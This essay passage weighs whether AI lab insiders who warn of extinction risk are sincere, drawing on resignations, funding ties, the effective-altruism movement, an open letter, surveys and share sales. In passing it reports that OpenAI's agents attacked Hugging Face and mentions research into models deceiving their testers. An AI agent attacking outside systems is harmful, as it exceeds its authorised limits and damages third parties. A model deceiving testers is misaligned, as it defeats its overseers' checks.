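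Strangers also investigated his employment. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeated a claim that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, not four as he had said, and paddo also says he joined in July. If they are right, he was about four months from his vesting cliff rather than two, and the timing of his departure is weaker evidence than it appears.

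According to The Standard, an AFP reporter noticed him occasionally staring into space more than two months after his resignation. He said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world than troubled by his own life.

These burdens count as part of his sacrifice, and the fame as a reward, only if he foresaw them. He could probably have predicted some hostility, but not months of it. At Stanford he said he was "not sure I made the right decision in leaving", because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). Someone who had resigned to become a celebrity would have had reason to keep that doubt to himself.

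### Where the leavers went

The next table lists eight people who left a lab between 2023 and 2026, who warned or complained publicly, and whose later work or plans are known. Few of their salaries are public, so the last column is a judgement.

| Person | After leaving | Likely income compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Took no other job in the industry | Lower |
| Leike | Joined Anthropic | Similar or higher |
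| Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit | Much lower |
| Brundage | Founded AVERI, which wants to audit AI companies | Lower |
| Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired | Became a hedge-fund trader | Possibly higher |
| Sharma | Planned a poetry degree and coaching | Much lower |
| Benton | Joined METR, an AI research organisation | Lower |
| Coxon | Plans to work for a non-profit | Much lower |

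Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and later wrote on X that "we may not survive" the race to build machines smarter than people. He had been on the British mathematics olympiad team with Coxon.

Most of the eight probably took a pay cut. The table leaves out people who quietly moved to a richer lab, but they gave no public warnings that need explaining. Non-profits cannot offer shares that might multiply in value, and their budgets are small compared with the labs'. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker associated with the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended a little over $2 million in grants for the AI Futures Project in 2025, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a commentary hostile to Coxon and his supporters. OpenAI's average stock award that year was $1.5 million. The grants would have covered that award and a $200,000 salary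 for one employee, with about $300,000 left over.

Money is therefore a poor explanation for moving from a lab to a safety charity, and influence is a better one. Kokotajlo runs his own organisation, and an interview with him on Joe Rogan's podcast was circulating in the week that Coxon resigned. An ambitious person might prefer that position to being one of several thousand employees at OpenAI. But in April 2024 Kokotajlo did not yet have an organisation, and he said that media attention scared him.

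### Offers to people who refuse to sign

Kokotajlo had already refused OpenAI's exit agreement when users of an internet forum began discussing how to reward him. One suggested that AI safety funders give him money or a social reward, partly to encourage others to refuse. Another said he might try to raise a substantial fraction of what Kokotajlo had lost, to set a precedent. Kokotajlo thanked them and told them not to worry about his family. OpenAI later let him keep his shares, so there was no longer a loss to make up.

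The second user also argued that signing such agreements, especially promises not to disparage an AI company, should probably disqualify people from leading AI safety organisations. A third user objected that ordinary confidentiality agreements are common and do little harm. He would apply the rule only to secret promises not to criticise, and only to jobs where others might take a person's silence about a lab as approval.

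Both proposals would make refusing less costly. For someone who sees an even chance of losing $2 million of vested shares, the expected loss falls from $1 million to $500,000 if she can rely on donors to replace half. If fame and a better career in AI safety are worth $600,000 to her, she would then gain by refusing, whatever she believed about AI. Each refusal would therefore reveal less about the critic's beliefs, though a funder who wants to free lab staff to speak may still think the scheme worthwhile because it would produce more criticism.

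One forum user preferred to pay for a lawsuit against OpenAI. A court ruling that the company could not take back vested shares would have protected every former employee, including those who didn't know about the donors. But refusing to sign the company's exit agreement would then have cost employees almost nothing, so it would have been almost no evidence that they believed their own warnings.

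Rewards of this kind may grow. In December 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called for a stronger effort to hold AI companies to account by investigative journalists, advocates and staff who object loudly, "sometimes even quitting and speaking up in public". He thought such work had achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talented people if staff conclude that the companies are "the bad guys".

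If donors follow his advice, a researcher who resigns will have more jobs and allies available. His argument would also give a believer a better reason to resign, since it suggests that resignations change what companies do. In the model, both R and b would rise, and whether resignations became better or worse evidence would depend on which rose more.

### Safety money that comes from the labs

Wealth from the AI companies pays for some of the scrutiny they receive. Redwood Research, one of the organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is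 waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection covers giving to every cause and is conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which so far only Anthropic has done.

Waiting for companies to go public has limited some donors' giving. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, someone asked an Anthropic investor whether he had taken any profits. He replied that illiquidity was a "big constraint to my philanthropy" and that his policy of investing in start-ups and redistributing the proceeds would not work well if powerful AI came very soon.

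Amuse on X finds it suspicious that Tallinn both invested in Anthropic and funds groups that spread Coxon's warning, but concedes that no document shows him directing anyone's post. The connection is a good reason to ask how independent these groups are. But a stake in Anthropic, like Coxon's OpenAI shares, would probably lose value if governments slowed the labs down, unless the new rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more. The more obvious danger is that charities hoping for gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff will criticise the company too gently. Someone who leaves a lab to work for such a charity has a financial reason to understate their fears.

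### The movement behind many of the warnings

Effective altruists, who include Moskovitz and Tallinn, overlap with the rationalists, a largely online community that prizes rigorous reasoning. Members of both groups were discussing the dangers of superhuman AI long before ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wider audience.

Coxon read it while at school. After university he joined a circle of London rationalists who wanted to remake British government, and lived in a residence where they met. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations, according to Townhall. The scholarship is some evidence that he was connected to the movement, but it is a poor explanation for his resignation, because he received it four years earlier and gave up far more by leaving Anthropic.

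In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-time doomer who entered the industry and then chose his moment to go public with the movement's help. Goertzel is right that the belief came before the job. But Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered Coxon as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend had once urged Coxon to give up pretraining, the work of building a model's basic abilities, because it could be dangerous for the world. He continued anyway, which someone motivated mainly by the movement's approval probably would not have done.

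The movement has not always approved of leaving, either. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a contributor complained that 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some that did not focus on safety. In another discussion there, *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, a commenter thought 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for the many people influenced by effective altruism who make AI more capable. Because a member could win approval by joining a lab or by denouncing one, the desire for approval is a weaker explanation for leaving.

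This recruitment limits what outsiders can learn from the number of worried insiders. If people who already feared AI were more likely to apply to the labs, many researchers there would be worried even if they had seen nothing frightening inside.

### Sacrifice as the price of belonging

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why some religious groups thrive while imposing strange diets, conspicuous clothes and bans on ordinary pleasures. Members of a congregation benefit from one another's enthusiasm, so people who take the benefits and contribute little make the group worse for everyone. In his model, burdensome rules keep such people out. The rules also make outside activities harder to enjoy, so those who join put more into the group. Consistent with this, surveys of American denominations found that members of stricter ones tended to attend and give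 more.

Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They compared the number of costly demands each commune made, such as giving up property or alcohol, with how long it survived. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. The study can't rule out the reverse explanation, that success allowed communes to be strict. The secular result is also a reason to doubt that findings about religious groups apply to effective altruists.

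In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that humans have evolved to give more weight to a belief when the people who hold it do things they would avoid if they did not believe it. His mathematical model showed that such acts can then keep a belief common in a population, even if holding it leaves people worse off. A resignation could spread fear of AI through a lab in this way without giving anyone there new information about the technology.

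In Iannaccone's account, a sacrifice demonstrates commitment to a group. That commitment can come from believing what the group teaches, but also from friendship or a sense of purpose. The rule proposed on the forum, that nobody who had promised to stay silent about a lab should lead a safety organisation, would require a sacrifice of this kind. Otherwise the movement requires few sacrifices from lab staff who join, and many of its members have become rich at the labs without having to leave the movement.

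### Believing because of a movement, and performing for it

An ideology can lead people to hold a belief, and it can also reward them for displaying one. Most people get most of their beliefs from books and friends. If Coxon fears AI because he read Bostrom at 16, his fear is as sincere as if he had reached it on his own.

People's agreement is weaker evidence that a belief is true when they got the belief from the same source. Suppose a researcher who examines the question independently is twice as likely to conclude that AI could kill everyone if that is true as if it is false. Ten researchers who reached this conclusion separately would multiply the odds that it is true by about 1,000. If all ten accepted it from the same book, their agreement would count as one opinion and only double the odds. Insiders who belong to the same movement fall between these extremes, since many of them have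 examined the arguments for themselves but among friends who already agreed.

A sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity if displaying the belief wins approval, because a person can enjoy the approval without holding the belief. But the approval appeals only to people who value the movement's good opinion, and most people outside the movement do not. The person most likely to pretend is a member who has quietly stopped believing but whose friends, housemates and employer still believe.

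Critics who call effective altruism (EA) quasi-religious can make a serious case. A commentator quoted in Townhall wrote of an "EA cult". The movement has a prophecy about the end of the world, a book that persuades teenagers and a pledge that resembles a tithe. Its donors pay for scholarships and later for jobs, and its members often live and socialise together. In this community, giving up money for the cause earns respect, while someone who admits to doubts might lose their friends and their career. Members who stop believing tend to drift away, which makes those who remain look unanimous. An outsider might therefore reasonably take a member's resignation from a lab as evidence only of loyalty to the movement.

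The main reply is that many insiders held the view before it brought them money or status. Coxon came across it as a schoolboy, years before safety researchers were well paid or famous. Sam Altman listed an AI attack among his fears in 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Goertzel thinks Coxon's publicity was part of an organised campaign, but still accepts that Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt". This reply is a good answer to the charge that insiders invented their fears for money, but a weaker one to the charge that they want approval, since a small circle of friends can reward someone for a belief long before the wider world does. Some may also believe it less than they once did but keep repeating it out of habit.

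A long-held belief is also less likely to rest on what the person saw inside a lab. Geoffrey Hinton, unusually, had worked on neural networks for decades before effective altruism existed, and changed his mind about the danger in his seventies as the technology improved. His fear is therefore better independent evidence of the danger than that of someone who was already afraid when they joined a lab.

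## Insiders who share the fear and stay

Most lab insiders who say they fear AI have not resigned, and critics can treat this as the best reason to doubt them. They can argue that if thousands of people at the labs believed their work might kill everyone, far more of them would leave, so the few departures show that a few people are sincere and suggest that the rest are not. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* mentions people who went further and thought that a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

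The argument about bombing is easy to answer, because someone can fear a catastrophe and still think violence is wrong or expect it to discredit the cause. Resigning is legal and harms nobody, so the small number of resignations is more surprising.

### How few have left

Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson left OpenAI and publicly blamed the dangers of AI or the company's conduct. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, so there was about one such departure for every 1,000 employees. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in a similar way. So did Jeffrey Ladish, who thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, or about 1,800 for each of these three departures.

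The counts are very incomplete because they omit everyone who left quietly, including people whom OpenAI's exit agreement silenced until May 2024. They also depend on the definition of a protest. Jeff Wu and Joe Benton voiced alarm after leaving Anthropic, and including them would raise its total to five, or one for every 1,060 employees. Google's total is unknown because several employees resigned over its Pentagon contract and its AI staff are a small part of its workforce.

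The staff numbers are also a poor basis for comparison because they include recruiters and salespeople. Departures may be much more common among safety researchers. Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture* reports that about half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. The source is weak, because a language model wrote the summary that contains the figure. The figure would also include people like Leike who moved to another lab. But if it is even roughly right, leaving was common among the employees who worked most closely on the danger.

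Even an exact count of protest resignations would not show how many of the remaining staff are sincere, because the count depends both on how many people believe the warnings and on how many of them resign. The next table shows three combinations that would each produce five protest resignations at Anthropic, assuming only believers resign in protest.

| Employees who believe AI could kill everyone | Share of them who resign in protest |
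|---|---|
| 50 (1% of staff) | 10% |
| 530 (10% of staff) | 0.9% |
| 2,650 (half of staff) | 0.2% |

A critic who infers from five resignations that hardly anyone at Anthropic is sincere is assuming that believers usually leave.

### Why a believer might stay

People often say they expect a disaster but don't change how they live. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). These people may still believe what they told the pollster, since most of them have no influence over AI, and giving up a chatbot would inconvenience them without making anyone safer.

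Lab staff have more influence, and whether a frightened employee should resign depends on what she thinks her resignation would change. Suppose a researcher who makes models more capable thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe once superhuman AI arrives. If she leaves, her lab loses a week replacing her, which would hardly change the risk, and her replacement might worry less than she did. She may still resign because she doesn't want to take part. Coxon, who did this kind of work, said he first decided to leave only because he couldn't be part of it any more. He later concluded that resigning could itself be useful, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

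A safety researcher has a stronger reason to stay. Suppose he thinks his work lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 19.9 per cent, and that a replacement would achieve half as much. By his own estimate, staying saves an average of four million lives. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave this kind of reason when he told interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

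Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, which the labs do not fully share with outsiders. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* compares this to building a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model deceives its testers can learn much more from inside the company that trained it.

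Employees can also put pressure on their managers, who need to keep them. After Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times. Coxon said at Stanford that the labs say they support slowing down, without meaning it, so that their employees don't leave en masse. If he is right, worried employees have some power because they might resign, and each loses that power by resigning.

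Critics inside the AI safety community dispute this reasoning. One contributor to the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked* wanted idealistic, talented people to reconsider careers at the labs, because their work supports the organisation creating the danger. Another agreed that safety researchers should avoid purely ceremonial roles, but was reluctant to conclude that nobody should work at a lab. If the safety researcher in the example makes his lab look trustworthy enough to move faster, he might raise the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead of lowering it. As with the founders' decision to build, the same fear would then be a reason to stay out. He cannot reliably tell which estimate is correct.

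The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in the same week that Coxon, who also feared AI, left Anthropic. Christiano said there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk enough, according to Ghaffary in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

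By November, Coxon's remarks at Stanford showed that he was no longer sure leaving did more good than safety research inside a lab would have. "Maybe I'll go back," he said, according to NDTV. He still feared AI but could no longer say whether that was a reason to work inside a lab or outside one, so a colleague who shared his fear could easily have decided to stay. His doubt is a weaker defence for people who make models more capable, as he did, because he was imagining a return to safety research.

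### The same reasons suit someone who stays for the money

An employee who thinks the warnings are nonsense but likes the salary can also claim that a replacement would be worse, or that he has more influence inside. Nobody can check what his replacement would have done. An insincere employee also does not have to invent an excuse, because colleagues and executives have already offered several.

Staying is therefore very weak evidence of what a person believes. In the earlier example, where 35 of 1,000 insiders resigned, learning that someone had stayed lowered the chance that they were sincere only from 50 to 49 per cent. The known protest resignations at Anthropic are a far smaller share of its staff, so staying there is even weaker evidence. It doesn't give much support to critics who see insincerity in the decision to stay or to the labs' defenders who see devotion.

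Many employees also have mixed motives. A researcher can believe that AI might kill everyone, enjoy earning millions and never look closely at whether her work helps. She is sincere about the danger but may be deceiving herself about her reasons for staying. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this could be used to justify pressing on, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

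A person's job helps a little in judging their reasons for staying. The need to study advanced models is a good reason for a safety researcher but a poor one for a recruiter, whose work is unlikely to make the models safer. Someone who took a pay cut to join a safety team would give stronger evidence that they believe the warnings, because a person who cared only about money would have had no reason to move.

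Anthropic asks applicants how they would feel if its stock became worthless, to learn about their motives, Mills reported in August 2026. Some applicants remember a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. But once applicants know which answer the company prefers, those motivated by money can give it too. Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the process, so many current staff probably never had to answer it.

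### Speaking while still employed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), backed Coxon on the day Coxon resigned. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He soon added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself (Financial Express, 2026).

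Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is better evidence of his sincerity than the percentage. A marketer might tell customers that AI is dangerously powerful, but would hardly tell them that the supplier doesn't know how to control it. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, so if Hubinger held shares, his post could have hurt his own finances by putting investors off. He did not have to fear the reaction such a post would usually get from an employer, though, because Anthropic had been warning the public about AI for years.

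Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), but gave no figures. Early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, so if he is right, senior staff may be more concerned because they were already worried when they joined, rather than because they know something alarming that others don't.

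Staff at other labs also raised concerns. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all". Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he honestly didn't know, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

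The non-profit Palisade Research later published interviews with 12 current and former lab employees. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Asked about the marketing objection, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative, since it approached people through its own contacts and safety team members are overrepresented.

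### What colleagues tell one another

The New York Times saw messages that Anthropic employees exchanged in a company chat after Coxon resigned. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and added that it was just public now. Another wrote that it was good that Coxon had taken "the group chat public."

Such messages may be franker than statements to the press, because their writers are not addressing customers or investors. Colleagues also know the technology and can recognise an exaggeration. Both writers and readers need accurate estimates to decide what to work on.

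Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If the warnings were marketing, insiders should sound more frightened in public than in private. He told Wired that his Anthropic colleagues used the words "endgame" and "crunch time" about the next year or two. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, explained the difference to The New York Times by saying that people had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist. Leahy and Coxon both want stricter controls on AI, so each had an interest in saying that people at the labs were privately afraid, but the messages support their account, at least for Anthropic.

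But a group can influence what its members say in private. At a company whose founders left OpenAI over safety, fear of AI is a respectable opinion, and an employee who thought Coxon was talking nonsense might have kept quiet while colleagues were praising him. "What we've all been saying" is one person's impression of what everyone thinks. Whoever showed the newspaper the messages may also have picked the ones that supported Coxon. And a company chat isn't completely private, because managers may read it and staff know that messages can leak.

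The New York Times also cited nine sources who described employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind meeting to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. A pause might lower the value of an employee's own shares, so asking for one is somewhat better evidence of fear than a message agreeing with Coxon. But an employee who expected the executives to refuse would have risked very little.

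According to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, Coxon also told the BBC that some AI workers were considering buying land because rapid progress might make the world unstable. This account is secondhand, and thinking about buying land costs nothing. Land, like Altman's supplies, would also be little protection against extinction.

### A letter with more than a thousand signatures

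On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the end of that day 1,134 people had signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total had reached 1,386 by early September. Based on the staff numbers given earlier, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 8 per cent of OpenAI's signed on the first day, though both companies' staff numbers were changing quickly.

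The letter is weak evidence that any particular signatory fears extinction. Signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) explained that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not demand an immediate slowdown. Someone who worried only about cyberattacks or unemployment could have signed, and so could someone who thought AI would probably be fine but wanted the option to slow it down.

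Signing was also safe, because a company can punish one critic but would struggle to dismiss hundreds of its researchers while its rivals are hiring. The companies had little reason to object. Dario Amodei, four of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed. OpenAI published a statement in support, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Some employees may have signed to please their managers, though the roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees who didn't sign evidently felt free not to.

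The June 2024 letter that Kokotajlo signed was riskier to sign, because it accused AI companies of silencing critics. Six of its 13 signatories (46 per cent) withheld their names, according to The Hill, compared with 24 per cent of those who signed in 2026. The smaller share suggests that staff saw less danger in being named in 2026. But 267 people still withheld their names from a public list that included Anthropic's chief executive. They could not have been seeking fame or approval, so their signatures are slightly better evidence of sincerity than a named employee's, although they too gave up nothing by signing.

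At least two of the named signatories, Coxon and Robert O'Callahan, resigned within months. In July, an observer could not have told from the list which signatories would soon resign.

### Anonymous surveys

Lab staff answering an anonymous survey would get no public reward for sounding frightened and would not risk annoying their employer. No published survey appears to have asked them how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone.

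The nearest attempt is an anonymous survey by Coventry University and AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection for AI workers. They have invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI to take part. Respondents don't have to name their company, and to catch impostors AIWI includes trivial questions that only people inside the industry could answer. The other questions are about whether staff have concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how companies handle complaints. AIWI has promised a report, which might show how many employees are afraid to speak but not how many fear extinction.

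Surveys of AI researchers in general are the best substitute. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed them in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. On average, the 1,489 people who answered one question put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18 per cent. The median was 10 per cent. In the group's 2022 survey, the typical answer was 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI.

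Those two answers from 2022 show how much the wording matters, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that responses are sensitive to framing. A bigger problem is that only about a tenth of the people approached for the latest survey responded. AI Impacts pays respondents to encourage participation, but people who worry about AI may still be more willing to answer. If the other nine-tenths would have given an average of 5 per cent, the true average would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. Most of the respondents also probably don't work at a leading lab, so the survey can't show whether insiders are more or less frightened than other researchers.

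Even so, the survey results make Hubinger's estimate look less like a sales pitch, because many people who own no shares in Anthropic and gain no audience by answering also give a figure of 10 per cent or more.

An older survey sampled a group closer to the people who warn about AI. Its organiser contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied, a better response rate of 38 per cent, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. Their estimates of the danger were notably higher than several other published ones, but people seldom choose to work in this field unless they already think the danger is serious.

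### Selling and giving away shares

Employees who stay can still show what they believe by what they do with their shares. An employee who expects a catastrophe might sell early to spend or donate the money while it is still useful. But Hubinger's level of fear, a 10 per cent risk over a decade, is a very weak reason to hurry, because it implies only about a 0.6 per cent chance of catastrophe between Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 and its listing in November. An employee with that fear and no other reason to sell should have accepted only about 0.6 per cent less per share in April than he expected to get in November. Those who sold in April got $25.91 a share, less than a third of the listing price of $83.

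People who sold shares in the April tender offer may have wanted to buy a house, thought it unwise to keep all their savings in one company, or considered AI companies overvalued. Those who kept their shares may have believed in the company or been waiting for a better price. Press reports give the size of the offer but not the sellers' reasons, so the sales are almost useless as evidence of what staff fear.

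Donations could reveal more, because the usual reasons for staying at a lab justify keeping the job but not the money. A safety researcher who stays for access to the models could give away most of his shares and keep that access, but someone who stays for the money would not make that gift. The gift would be especially good evidence if it were anonymous, irrevocable, and made to a group campaigning to slow the labs down, since the group's success might reduce the value of his remaining shares.

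Keeping the money is much weaker evidence of insincerity, as it was in Coxon's case. An employee may also be waiting until he can sell his shares, or giving privately. There appear to be no public figures on how many lab employees have donated shares to reduce the danger from AI, or how much they have given.
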